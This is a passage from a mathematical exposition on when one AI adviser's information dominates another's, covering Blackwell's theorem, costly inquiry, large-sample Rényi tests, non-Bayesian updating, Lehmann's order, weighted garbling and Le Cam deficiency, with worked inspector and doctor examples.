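So far, the recipient's other information has been fixed in advance. But a doctor who reads an AI's risk score can still order tests or look through old records, and the score may affect how much she investigates. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a recipient who reads an AI's advice, chooses how much more to find out at a cost, and then acts.

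She is fully Bayesian and maximises the payoff from her action minus the cost of her inquiry. The cost is proportional to how much the inquiry reduces her uncertainty on average, measured in the main examples by Shannon's entropy. Chen and colleagues focus mostly on decision quality, which they define as the payoff before subtracting the cost. A hospital might judge a doctor by this measure, because it can observe her treatment decisions more easily than the effort behind them.

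In the simplest example, 30% of patients are low-risk, 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful, and 10% are severely ill. Treatment has a value of 1 for a low-risk patient, −3 for a patient it harms, and 3 for a severely ill patient. Leaving a patient untreated has a value of 0.

Without AI, the doctor investigates and treats 86% of the severely ill patients, 44% of the low-risk ones and about 1% of those whom treatment would harm. Suppose an AI flags every severely ill patient and nobody else. The doctor treats the flagged patients. Each unflagged patient is now twice as likely to be harmed by treatment as to be low-risk, and finding the low-risk ones is no longer worth the effort. She stops investigating and treats none of the unflagged patients.

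| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of inquiry | 0.244 | 0 |
| Doctor's net payoff | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Perfect information about the severely ill patients has lowered decision quality by 17.6%. The doctor now treats all of them and no longer harms anyone by mistake, but she has less reason to investigate, and the low-risk patients lose more than the other patients gain. Her beliefs are correct throughout, so the loss doesn't come from trusting the AI too much.

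Decision quality therefore doesn't always rise with informativeness. Whenever some advice lowers it, Chen and colleagues construct a continuous series of AIs, each Blackwell-dominating the ones before it, along which decision quality first falls and then rises. In the treatment example, suppose we show the doctor the flag for a randomly chosen share of patients. As that share grows from zero (no AI) to one, decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If we then replace the flag with a full diagnosis for a growing share of patients, decision quality rises to 0.600.

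With only two states, advice never lowers decision quality in the model, whatever the actions and payoffs, and for every cost function of this kind. Advice can then make the doctor more or less sure, but it can't divert her from one distinction to another. Under entropy costs, advice also never lowers decision quality when the task is to name the correct category and all categories matter equally, or when there are at most three categories. With three important categories and a minor fourth, advice can draw her attention to the minor one, though in the paper's example this lowers decision quality by less than 1%.

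Under entropy costs, advice never lowers the recipient's own net payoff. She could ignore the advice and carry out the same inquiry as before, which on average would cost no more, because the advice has already removed some of the uncertainty that the inquiry would resolve.

With other cost functions, even the doctor's net payoff can fall. Chen and colleagues give an example, using a quadratic measure of uncertainty, in which advice lowers decision quality from 1.113 to 0.863 and net payoff from 0.629 to 0.496. A rational doctor can end up worse off because the cost of an inquiry depends on what she believes when she begins it, so advice can raise the cost of her original plan.

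If every test had a fixed price instead, and its errors were independent of the AI's given the state, Blackwell's theorem would apply to the doctor's net payoff, because we could treat each plan (which tests to order and what to do after each result) as a single action with an expected payoff in each state. More informative advice could never make her worse off, but it could still make her patients worse off, because their payoffs don't include the price of the tests.

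### Many independent answers

Blackwell ended his discussion of combined experiments by asking whether the converse of his result holds. If two independent answers from P dominate two independent answers from Q, must one answer from P dominate one from Q?

They need not. The all-or-nothing AI from the previous section identifies the part's condition with certainty half the time and otherwise answers "unsure". One answer from it is incomparable with one answer from the 80% AI. An inspector who only wants to be right is right 75% of the time with the all-or-nothing AI and 80% of the time with the 80% AI, but only the all-or-nothing AI can give certainty.

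Two independent answers from the all-or-nothing AI are both "unsure" only a quarter of the time, so she is right 87.5% of the time. A second answer from the 80% AI can only agree with the first or create a tie, so she is still right 80% of the time.

This one comparison is enough to prove that two answers from the all-or-nothing AI dominate two answers from the 80% AI for everyone. Börgers's threshold test requires checking only the posteriors that the all-or-nothing AI can produce, which are 0, 1/2 and 1. The two sides are equal at 0 and 1, and at 1/2 the test compares how often this inspector is right.

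Against the 90% AI, the all-or-nothing AI needs more answers. The same test gives:

| Independent answers from each AI | Error with all-or-nothing AI | Error with 90% AI | Does all-or-nothing dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | No |
| 5 | 1.56% | 0.86% | No |
| 6 | 0.78% | 0.86% | Yes |
| 7 | 0.39% | 0.27% | No |
| 8 | 0.20% | 0.27% | Yes |
| 9 | 0.098% | 0.089% | No |
| 10 | 0.049% | 0.089% | Yes |

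The all-or-nothing AI dominates once the recipient has ten or more answers. With fewer, it dominates for some numbers of answers but not for others, because an even-numbered answer from the 90% AI can at most create a tie and so doesn't reduce the error.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, work out when one channel dominates another for every sufficiently large number of independent answers. For two states, the test uses a family of measures called Rényi divergences, one for each positive number t:

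$$R_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\log\sum_s P(s\mid\text{faulty})^{\,t}\,P(s\mid\text{sound})^{\,1-t}.$$

At t = 1, the measure is the formula's limit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each measure describes how much the two rows of the channel's table differ, and the value of t determines how much weight it gives to answers that are strong evidence.

By the theorem, P eventually dominates Q exactly when P has the higher Rényi divergence for every t, in both orderings of the two states. The theorem assumes that none of Q's answers gives certainty, and that P and Q differ in the strongest evidence they can give for each state. When the strongest evidence is equal, this comparison can fail as a test of dominance.

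One direction follows from two properties of these divergences. Each one corresponds to a decision problem, so if n answers from P dominate n answers from Q, the n answers from P must have the higher divergence. Divergences also add up over independent answers, so n answers have n times the divergence of one, and the comparison between P and Q is the same for every n.

The other direction uses the theory of large deviations, which describes how quickly unlikely events become rarer as a sample grows. After many answers, a recipient makes a mistake only if she receives an unusually misleading run. The Rényi divergences determine how fast the probability of such a run shrinks.

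In our example, the sum in the formula at t = 1/2 is 0.5 for the all-or-nothing AI and 0.6 for the 90% AI. After n answers, the inspector's error shrinks roughly like 0.5ⁿ with the all-or-nothing AI and 0.6ⁿ with the 90% AI, so the all-or-nothing AI must eventually give the smaller error. In the limit, each of its answers is worth at least 1.36 answers from the 90% AI, since 0.5 is about 0.6 to the power 1.36. Yet a single answer from the all-or-nothing AI carries less Shannon information, 0.5 bits compared with 0.53 for the 90% AI.

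These results apply to answers that are independent given the state. Asking one language model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce such answers, because if the model has learned something false about a chemical, it may repeat the mistake in every answer. Independent answers could come from AIs that examine separate samples of the chemical, provided the AIs don't share such mistakes.

Mu and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, some independent third source can make an incomparable pair comparable exactly when the Rényi divergences rank the pair. The hammer test, which is right 70% of the time, does this for the all-or-nothing AI and the 80% AI. If the inspector also has the hammer result, the all-or-nothing AI dominates.

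They remark that any more informative third source would work too, but this pair is a counterexample. Suppose the hammer test is right 90% of the time, and an inspector loses 9 by shipping a faulty part and 1 by scrapping a sound one. With the 80% AI, she ships when the AI and the hammer both indicate a sound part, and gains 0.27 over scrapping everything. With the all-or-nothing AI, she gains only 0.25, so the ranking no longer holds with the better hammer test.

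### Three states

For more than two states, Mu and colleagues derived similar conditions that are necessary for eventual dominance, and conjectured that they were also sufficient. The conditions compare averages of products of powers of the likelihood ratios, which generalise the Rényi divergences. Liu disproved the conjecture in 2026 with two yes/no channels about three states. In factory terms, each AI either flags a part or doesn't:

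| | Chance of a flag if sound | If cracked | If rusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Q | 1/2 | 3/5 | 4/15 |

This pair meets all the conditions, but P never dominates Q, however many independent answers we take from each. We can see why from two likelihood ratios. The first is the probability of the n answers for a cracked part divided by their probability for a sound one, and the second is the same ratio with a rusted part in place of the cracked one. With P, each flag multiplies the first ratio by 8/5 and the second by 2/5, and each answer without a flag does the reverse. Each answer therefore multiplies the product of the two ratios by 16/25. After n answers from P, the product is (16/25)ⁿ, so every possible pair of ratios lies on one hyperbola.

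If Q flags the part n times in a row, the ratios are (6/5)ⁿ and (8/15)ⁿ. Their product is also (16/25)ⁿ, so this point lies on the same curve. If Q's answers were a garbling of P's, the point would have to be a weighted average of points that P can produce. But the curve is a hyperbola, and because it bends, an average of different points on it lies off the curve. P would therefore have to produce this exact point.

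No set of n reports from P can give the same ratio as n flags in a row from Q. If P flags the part m times out of n, the ratio is 2ⁿ⁺²ᵐ/5ⁿ. If Q flags it all n times, the ratio is 2ⁿ3ⁿ/5ⁿ. These are equal only if 2²ᵐ = 3ⁿ, which is impossible because no power of 2 equals a positive power of 3.

The counterexample depends on the two products being exactly equal, which would be a coincidence in estimated tables. It does not show whether the conditions are sufficient for pairs without such an equality.

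## Does the ranking hold for a recipient who does not reason as a Bayesian?

Every recipient so far, including the doctor who stopped investigating, has known the AI's error rates and drawn the right conclusions from them. Blackwell's theorem assumes that the recipient knows the channel, updates by Bayes' rule, maximises her expected payoff, and decides alone, so nobody else acts differently because she has information.

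The last assumption fails in many games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives an example in which the player who moves second does worse if she gets more information before her move, because the other player anticipates this and plays differently. By contrast, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that more information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game.

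The ordering still holds for some recipients who do not maximise expected payoff. Suppose a recipient has several priors in mind and judges each plan by the prior under which it does worst. *Informativeness orders over ambiguous experiments* (Wang, 2022) reports an earlier result by Çelen that the recipient still prefers the dominating channel, provided she can commit in advance to what she will do after each answer. The first two assumptions, that the recipient knows the channel and updates correctly, are much harder to relax.

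### Taking an 80% channel for a 99% one

The aircraft inspector loses 5 if he ships a faulty part and 1 if he scraps a sound one. If he knows that his AI is right 80% of the time, he ignores it and scraps everything, which has an expected loss of 0.5.

Now suppose he believes that the AI is right 99% of the time. After "sound", he thinks the probability of a fault is 0.01 when it is actually 0.2, so he ships the part. One part in ten is faulty and called "sound", and one in ten is sound and called "faulty". His expected loss is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 without the AI. If shipping a faulty part cost him 50, he would still ship after "sound", and his expected loss would be 5.1, compared with the same 0.5 without the AI.

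This inspector overreacts, meaning that the correct posterior lies between his prior and his own posterior. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study how much a recipient can lose by overreacting. In their model, a hostile person who knows how the recipient updates, but not which answer she received, offers her a choice of actions, which she may decline. For example, the hostile person could offer the inspector a bet that pays 1 if the part is sound and costs 9 if it is faulty. After "sound", the inspector expects to gain 0.9 and accepts, but he actually loses 1 on average. This average loss grows in proportion to the stakes, so it has no upper limit.

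Underreaction is much safer. Suppose a recipient believes a 99% accurate AI is only 80% accurate, and the hostile person offers a bet that pays 5 if the part is sound and costs 1 if it is faulty. She accepts it after either answer, losing 0.94 on average after "faulty" but gaining 4.94 on average after "sound". Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no set of actions can make an underreacting recipient worse off on average than if she declined everything. Any action she wrongly takes after one answer must also look attractive at her prior, and her gains from it after other answers at least make up for the loss.

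They suggest that this safety may explain why people mostly underreact in experiments that state the prior and the error rates explicitly. Surveys of professional forecasters, households and investors, however, find that these groups overreact to news.

### Why Bayes' rule is nearly the only safe rule

An underreacting recipient never does worse with some information than with none, but she can do worse with more information than with less. The following example adapts one from Whitmeyer (2024), *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, to the factory. Half of all parts are faulty, and repairing a part gains 20 if it is faulty and loses 30 if it is sound. A mechanic should therefore repair a part when the probability of a fault is above 0.6. The mechanic in this example underreacts by averaging the correct posterior with her prior of 0.5.

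One AI gives one of three answers, each with probability 1/3. A second AI replaces the first two answers with the single answer "faulty", so its output is a garbling of the first AI's.

| Answer | Correct probability of a fault | Her probability | True average gain from a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely faulty" | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 13.75 |
| "Probably faulty" | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 1.25 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 0.25 | −30 |
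| "Faulty" (merged) | 0.75 | 0.625 | 7.5 |

With the merged answer, she repairs two thirds of all parts and gains an average of 5 per part. With the more detailed AI, she repairs only the parts that are "very likely faulty" and gains 4.58. A Bayesian would gain 5 with either.

Whitmeyer calls an updating rule Blackwell monotone if a more informative channel never lowers the recipient's expected payoff in any decision problem. The recipient chooses her action based on her own beliefs, but Whitmeyer calculates her expected payoff using the correct probabilities. The rule is strictly Blackwell monotone if a strictly more informative channel also always raises her expected payoff in at least one decision problem.

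The main theorem covers rules that distort beliefs in a fixed way, so that whenever the correct posterior is x, the recipient believes φ(x), whatever channel the answer came from. Bayes' rule is the only one of these rules that is strictly Blackwell monotone.

To see why, let W(x) be the recipient's true expected payoff when the correct posterior is x and she takes the action that looks best under her own belief φ(x). By the convex-order form of Blackwell's theorem, more information never hurts her if and only if W is convex in every decision problem, however she breaks ties. A convex function can't jump in the interior of its domain.

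Suppose she misreads x as y. We can choose two actions that look equally good to her at y, although one is worse at x. If she read some beliefs arbitrarily close to x as anything other than y, she could choose differently there than at x, and W would jump. She must therefore read every belief near x as y too. The same argument applies to each of those beliefs, so the region she reads as y keeps growing. It can stop only at y, where her reading is correct.

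With two states, beliefs lie on a line and the single point y cuts it in two, so the region can stop at y. This allows rules that Whitmeyer calls extreme-belief aversion. For example, a recipient might never let the probability of a fault go below 0.2 or above 0.8, but otherwise update correctly. More information never hurts her, but it may not help. She does equally well with the 80% AI and the 90% AI, so her rule is not strictly Blackwell monotone.

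With three or more states, a single point can't divide the space of beliefs in two, and the misread region covers the whole interior of that space. So the only continuous Blackwell-monotone rules are Bayes' rule and holding one fixed belief whatever the answer.

Sensible-looking caution can therefore backfire when there are three states. Suppose an inspector caps the probability of any condition at 80% and scales up the other probabilities to make up the difference. Shipping a part gains 1 if it is sound, loses 5 if it is cracked and loses 1 if it is rusted, while scrapping it gains nothing.

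One AI gives an answer after which the correct probabilities for a part are 90% sound, 5% cracked and 5% rusted. The recipient reads this as 80%, 10% and 10%, ships the part and gains 0.6 on average. A more detailed AI splits this answer into two equally common ones, "90% sound, otherwise cracked" and "90% sound, otherwise rusted". She should ship after both, but she reads the first as a 20% chance of a crack and scraps the part, so her average gain falls to 0.4. This can't happen with two states, because all the remaining probability must go to the other state.

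There are exceptions if the distortion may depend on the channel. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the recipient limits her beliefs less strictly when the channel is more informative. Starting from even odds, she keeps them between 0.18 and 0.82 with the 90% AI, and between 0.32 and 0.68 with the 80% AI. This rule is strictly Blackwell monotone although it isn't Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) finds that the garbling order can express the value of information only under "divisible" updating rules, which it describes as essentially Bayesian.

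For a single decision problem, many more updating rules ensure that better information never hurts the recipient. Whitmeyer proves that a recipient who uses such a rule behaves, except possibly at some extreme beliefs, like a Bayesian who overlooks some of the available actions. An inspector who never considers repairing a part does worse than one who does, but better information still can't hurt him.

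### Fixed rules and mixed audiences

Some recipients are institutions or programs that follow a fixed rule. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, consider someone who collects data for such a recipient and can't change the rule. For one fixed rule and one set of payoffs, if the rule depends only on the posterior, they prove that more information never hurts exactly when the expected payoff is convex in the posterior. (They state this in terms of losses, so their condition is concavity.)

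In one of their experiments, the recipient was an image classifier that they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. It had to recognise handwritten digits measured by a noisy sensor, and a separate program decided which parts of each image to measure precisely. The classifier was most accurate when the researchers trained that program specifically for it, and did worse when the program aimed to collect as much information as possible about the digit. The classifier had learned mostly from images that were sharp either at the top or at the bottom, so it couldn't make full use of the extra information.

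Iqbal and Rainforth also show that a varied audience can restore the guarantee on average, even if it fails for every individual. Suppose readers should act when the probability of a fault is above t, but each uses a personal cutoff. If the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share x of readers act when the posterior is x. The average payoff is then proportional to x(x − t), which is convex, so more information never lowers the average. The payoff of a single reader with the wrong cutoff jumps at that cutoff, so more information can hurt that reader. The average guarantee can also fail if many readers share the same wrong cutoff. It also requires the reader's rule to be unrelated to the state, so it may not cover an AI whose most credulous readers tend to ask about the most dangerous chemicals.

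### Unknown and mixed channels

A recipient may be unsure of the error rates. Wang calls a channel ambiguous if its table depends on an unknown quantity, such as the quality of a batch of medical tests. One ambiguous channel is better than another for everyone exactly when it Blackwell-dominates the other after we average both over the unknown quantity, whatever probabilities we use. This result also assumes that recipients can commit to a plan or are otherwise consistent over time.

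One channel can dominate another at every value of the unknown quantity and still be less useful to a reader who doesn't know that value. Suppose an AI is either always right or always wrong, and its reader doesn't know which. In both cases its table dominates the 80% AI's. But if she thinks the two cases equally likely, she learns nothing about the part from its answer, and she would do better with the 80% AI.

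In an example from Wang, one hospital's test has unknown rates of false positives and false negatives, each between 0% and 2%. A second test has a known rate of 1% for both. The two tests are incomparable, because one recipient may believe the first test's rates are below 1% and another may believe they are above it. If all recipients judged tests by the worst case, they would accept the known test in place of the unknown one.

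A related problem arises when answers come from several sources. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a reader who sees where each answer came from with one who sees only the answer, as in a summary written by a language model. Both know how common each source is. The second reader effectively has a single channel, the average of all the sources' tables. The first does at least as well in every decision problem, because she can ignore the source labels.

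Suppose a third of answers come from an AI that is always right, a third from one that always answers "faulty", and a third from one that always answers "sound". Without labels showing which AI answered, the answers form a channel that is right two thirds of the time. The aircraft inspector gets no value from it, because after "sound" the probability of a fault is still 1/3. With labels, he can safely ship the one part in six that the reliable AI calls "sound", so the answers are worth 1/6 to him.

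Immorlica and colleagues prove that more data can make up for missing labels when there are two states and two answers, and no source is worse than useless. In this example, their bound implies that, in large samples, a reader without labels needs at most about seven times as many answers to match a reader with labels. The bound grows as the average channel gets closer to useless. If half the sources were always right and half always wrong, no number of unlabelled answers would help.

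### What novices learned from a miscalibrated AI

The experiment on white blood cells, reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* in November 2026, gives some evidence of how real people respond to two displays that Blackwell's ordering treats as equal. One hundred novices saw the cautious probabilities, another hundred saw the recalibrated ones, and another hundred saw only the category.

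In the experiment, participants first judged the probability that each of 100 cells was cancerous, and saw the correct answer after each judgment. Next, they judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction instead of the correct answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or AI, and were more likely to win a $4 bonus if their probabilities were accurate.

Calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and stayed about the same in the other two. Accuracy, with any probability above 50% counted as a verdict of cancerous, rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

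Better calibration could mean two things. Participants might have learned which cells were hard to judge, or they might simply have softened all their judgments. To separate these, the researchers first translated each person's stated probabilities x into what they meant in practice, by fitting the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha\log\frac{x}{1-x}+\beta,$$

where p is the actual chance that the cell is cancerous. If α is below 1, the person's judgments are too extreme. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, the average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. At the group's average values of α and β, a stated 90% meant a 68% chance before exposure to the AI and a 76% chance afterwards.

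This translation cancels any uniform softening, so if the translated judgments became more spread out, participants must have learned to tell the cells apart better. The researchers compared the distributions of first and final judgments by the area under their cumulative curves, as in the integrated-distribution test. In all three groups, the final judgments were a mean-preserving spread of the first ones, but only barely, and the groups didn't visibly differ. The AI's own predictions were far more informative. The researchers conclude that people had picked up the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells warranted it. They had not planned this comparison and made it by inspecting graphs, so it is weaker evidence than the calibration result.

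An ideal Bayesian would learn the same amount from the cautious and recalibrated probabilities, apart from small losses when the display rounded them to whole percentages. The bare category is a garbling of either. The novices, however, learned more from one set of probabilities than from the other, and no more from the recalibrated probabilities than from the category. The wording of an answer therefore affected how much these people learned, an effect that Blackwell's ordering leaves out.

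The results don't contradict the ordering, though, because it doesn't cover what people learn for later use. The paper also cites earlier research in which people making decisions with an AI's help were more accurate when its stated probabilities were more extreme, because they trusted the AI more. The best display for learning may therefore be the wrong one for helping people with an immediate decision.

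We can also treat the participants as a source of answers. A reader who knew exactly how each participant exaggerated would gain almost nothing from their improved calibration, because she could already translate a stated 90% into 68%. Only a reader who took the stated probabilities at face value would benefit.

### Independent of goals and priors, but not of competence

When one AI Blackwell-dominates another, the ranking holds whatever recipients want and however likely they thought each state was, but it assumes that they know each AI's error rates and use them correctly. A developer can publish the error rates, but recipients still have to apply them.

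Blackwell's ranking holds for any prior, but only when each recipient's expected payoff is calculated from her own prior, which may be wrong. Suppose an inspector who only wants to be right thinks that 60% of parts are faulty, when in fact 95% are. Without AI, she scraps everything and is right 95% of the time. With the 80% AI, she ships the parts it calls "sound", because she thinks that only 27% of them are faulty, and she is right 80% of the time. The AI has lowered her accuracy by 15 percentage points, although by her own prior it has raised it from 60% to 80%. She knows the AI's error rates and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so her only mistake is her prior.

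## Can weaker or approximate rankings compare more channels?

In 2021, AI safety researchers discussed whether Blackwell's ordering could help define knowledge. They wanted to distinguish a robot vacuum cleaner that had learned human psychology from one that had only recorded data about its owners. One objection was that any information is useful under some payoff function, so an ordering that covers every decision problem can't separate relevant information from irrelevant information.

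The objection also applies to comparisons between AIs. Suppose one AI detects faults with 99% accuracy, and another reports only whether a part's serial number is odd or even. If the list of states includes serial numbers, the fault detector doesn't dominate, because a gambler who has bet on the serial number would prefer the second AI. Removing serial numbers from the list excludes the gambler, but not recipients with unusual stakes. An inspector who loses 2,000 by shipping a faulty part and 1 by scrapping a sound one still prefers the AI that never misses a fault to one that is right 99.9% of the time.

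A developer can compare more pairs of channels by leaving out some decision problems, or by keeping them all and ignoring small advantages. Either way, some recipients get a weaker guarantee from the ranking.

### When higher actions suit higher states

Many decisions have a natural order. A more worn part needs a more thorough repair, and a more toxic chemical needs more careful handling. In a monotone decision problem, the states and the actions are both ordered, and if a higher action beats a lower one in some state, it does at least as well as the lower one in every higher state.

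The statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an ordering for such problems in 1988. It applies to channels whose answers also have an order, with higher answers indicating higher states. For any two answers, the ratio of the higher one's probability to the lower one's must never fall as the state rises.

Lehmann stated the condition in terms of quantiles. Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, showed that it amounts to garbling with a special kind of noise, and Cheng and Kim give a version for finite tables. Each state θ has its own garbling table, and

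$$Q(t\mid\theta)=\sum_s P(s\mid\theta)\,G_\theta(t\mid s).$$

If these tables were unrestricted, every channel would be a garbling of every other. The noise may therefore depend on the state only in a misleading direction. For each answer s and each cut-off, the probability that the noise produces an answer above the cut-off must not increase as the state increases.

The decisive AI from Blackwell's 1951 paper recommends replacing a part with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. An example from Kim lets us compare it with a more hesitant AI.

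| | Chance of "replace" if new | If worn | If broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive AI | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hesitant AI | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The decisive AI doesn't Blackwell-dominate the hesitant one. In any ordinary garbling of the decisive AI, the figure for worn parts is halfway between the other two. That would make it 5/12, but the hesitant AI's figure is 1/3.

A clerk who can see the parts could still turn the decisive AI's answers into the other's. He would change "replace" to "keep" one time in three, whatever the part's condition. He would change "keep" to "replace" only for new parts, one time in six. Since this second change raises the answer only for parts in the best condition, the noise meets Lehmann's requirement, and the decisive AI ranks higher.

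Kim proves that such noise never helps in a monotone problem. Suppose a mechanic with the hesitant AI takes higher actions after "replace" than after "keep". Someone with the decisive AI could imitate her with the clerk's help. But for each answer of the decisive AI, the clerk's noise leads to a backward plan, with higher actions for new parts than for broken ones. In a monotone problem, for any backward plan, some single action does at least as well in every state. For example, take a plan that replaces new parts and keeps broken ones. If replacing is better for new parts, it is at least as good for broken ones, so replacing everything does at least as well as the plan. If replacing isn't better for new parts, keeping everything does at least as well. So for each answer, the imitator can take a single action without the clerk and do at least as well.

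Lehmann's order covers every recipient with a monotone problem, whatever her prior. Kim extends it to recipients whose actions aren't one-dimensional, such as a seller who chooses a menu of quantities and prices.

Lehmann's order leaves out a laboratory that buys only worn parts because it wants to study wear. Suppose half of all parts are worn, a quarter are new and a quarter are broken. The decisive AI can't help the laboratory guess which parts are worn, because the probability that a part is worn stays at 1/2 after either answer. With the hesitant AI, that probability is 8/15 after "keep" and 4/9 after "replace", so the laboratory guesses correctly 13 times in 24. Such a laboratory is unusual but not absurd, and a developer who relies on Lehmann's order has to be willing to ignore it.

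Lehmann's order is also easy to check. Kim cites a result by Jewitt that, for channels with ordered answers, P ranks above Q exactly when it Blackwell-dominates Q on every pair of states. The test with two posteriors is therefore enough for yes/no answers. It also follows that Lehmann's order ranks no more channels than Blackwell's when there are only two states, so the never-misses and no-false-alarms channels remain unranked.

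### Choices between two actions

For cases like sound, cracked and rusted parts, which have no natural order, *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) restricts the number of actions instead. Its ordering covers every recipient who chooses between two actions and is the same as the comparison of solids described earlier.

If we assign a number to each state, we can calculate the expected number under each posterior. P dominates Q in the linear convex order if, for every assignment of numbers, the expected numbers from P are a mean-preserving spread of those from Q. Chen shows that this is equivalent to P Blackwell-dominating Q whenever the states are merged into two groups, however we group them and whatever the frequencies within each group. The ordering therefore covers everyone who wants to know the answer to any single yes/no question about the state.

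For example, the linear convex order ranks the AI that names a part's condition half the time, and otherwise answers "don't know", above the AI that only rules out one of the two wrong conditions. Chen calculates that the naming AI ranks higher in this order exactly when it names the condition at least half the time. Blackwell's ordering leaves the pair unranked even if the naming AI succeeds 999 times in 1,000, because the mechanic with three treatments would still prefer the other AI.

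The ordering also covers some recipients with more than two actions. It covers an inspector who decides separately whether to repaint a part and whether to weld it, if the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two decisions. It also covers someone choosing a temperature or a dose, provided that for every belief her expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. Her choice is then equivalent to a series of yes/no decisions about whether to go one step higher. The mechanic's three treatments don't lie on such a scale, so the ordering doesn't cover her.

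Chen finds that the ordering is no weaker than Blackwell's when the better channel has no redundant answer, meaning that no column of its table is a weighted sum of the others. The naming AI has a redundant answer, "don't know", whose column is the sum of the other three. Restricting recipients to two actions does not let us rank any more pairs of yes/no AIs.

### A guaranteed share of the value

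It is also possible to keep every recipient and promise each of them less. *Weighted Garbling* does this by letting the garbler give some answers more weight than others:

$$Q(t\mid\theta)=\sum_s P(s\mid\theta)\,\gamma(s)\,G(t\mid s).$$

Each weight γ(s) must be nonnegative and the same in every state. The size of the weighted garbling, β, is the smallest achievable value of the largest weight. An ordinary garbling has size 1.

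If Q is a weighted garbling of P with size β, then P is worth at least 1/β times as much as Q in every decision problem, and 1/β is the largest factor for which this is true.

Suppose an AI stays silent about half of all parts, chosen at random, and is right about 90% of the others. The first inspector, who only wants to be right, gets a value of 0.2 from this AI and 0.3 from the 80% AI, which comments on every part. The aircraft inspector gets 0.1 from the partly silent AI and nothing from the 80% AI, so the two AIs are incomparable.

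Suppose we give the often-silent AI's two verdicts a weight of 1.5 and its silence a weight of 0.5. The reweighted channel gives a verdict on three quarters of parts. If a clerk replaces the remaining silences with coin tosses, the answers are right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% of the time, as with the 80% AI. The size is therefore at most 1.5, and the often-silent AI is worth at least two thirds as much as the 80% AI to everybody. No larger fraction holds for everybody, because the first inspector gets exactly two thirds.

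The guarantee can be proved by supposing that, after each answer s, the recipient tosses a coin that lands heads with probability γ(s)/β. The weighted probabilities of the answers sum to 1 in every state, so heads has probability 1/β in every state and the toss gives no information about the part. If the coin lands heads, the answers follow the reweighted channel, and she can garble them to imitate Q. If it lands tails, she can still do at least as well as with no AI.

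P ranks above Q in this ordering whenever every posterior from Q is a weighted average of posteriors from P. With two states, only the most extreme posteriors need comparing. The ordering therefore doesn't rank the 90% AI above the never-misses AI, because the never-misses AI's answer "sound" is certain to be right. The 90% AI also can't guarantee every inspector any positive share of the never-misses AI's value, since some inspectors get nothing from the 90% AI and something from the never-misses one.

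If Q is a weighted garbling of P, some recipients can eventually get the full value of Q from P, not just a share of it. These recipients can repeat the same test many times before making one irreversible choice, while the state changes from one round to the next. There is a number of rounds beyond which every such recipient does at least as well with P as with Q, provided her initial beliefs are not too extreme. In an example from the paper, an administrator interviews applicants one after another and hires one. Her questions may reveal nothing about most applicants, but if there are enough applicants, she can wait for one about whom the questions are revealing.

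### Judging a whole batch without a prior

Rosenthal's ordering assumes the recipient sees the AI's answers about a whole batch of parts instead of just one. The recipient knows the AI's table and the exact frequency of each answer, but has no prior about how common each condition is. She judges each action by its worst result across all the mixtures of conditions that could have produced those frequencies.

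P is at least as good as Q for all such recipients exactly when Q = PΓ for some matrix Γ. Unlike a garbling table, Γ can have negative entries.

Suppose a grading AI has the following channel:

| | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Worn | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A second AI always reports correctly whether a part is new, but can't tell worn parts from broken ones. The second AI is better for someone who wants to know whether a single part is new, because the grading AI gives a B to half of all new parts and half of all worn parts.

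The grading AI is better for a whole batch. Suppose it gives 20% of parts an A, 35% a B and 45% a C. Only new parts get an A, and half of them do, so 40% of the batch is new. The other half of the new parts get a B, which accounts for 20 of the 35 percentage points of Bs. The remaining 15 points come from half of the worn parts, so 30% of the batch is worn and the other 30% is broken. The recipient would learn from the second AI's answers only that 40% of the parts are new.

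The ordering suits a regulator who sets policy from overall statistics, but is useless for comparing answers that people read one at a time. With exact frequencies, even an AI that is right 51% of the time reveals what share of a batch is faulty, so the ordering ranks it equal to one that is right 99% of the time.

### How close is one channel to dominating another?

Lehmann's order, the linear convex order and weighted garbling all fail to rank the channel that never misses against the channel that never gives a false alarm. Apart from the size of a weighted garbling, they also show only whether two channels are ranked, so a tiny change in a table can change the result. Measuring how far one channel is from dominating another avoids both problems.

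The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced such a measure in 1964, called the deficiency of P relative to Q:

$$\delta(P,Q)=\min_G\,\max_\theta\,\tfrac12\sum_t\Bigl|\,Q(t\mid\theta)-\sum_s P(s\mid\theta)\,G(t\mid s)\Bigr|.$$

The deficiency δ of P relative to Q is the error of the best imitation of Q that can be made by garbling P, measured in the state where that error is largest. It is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a recipient with P can match any strategy that uses Q to within δ in expected payoff, in every state. Le Cam proved that no smaller number works for all such decision problems.

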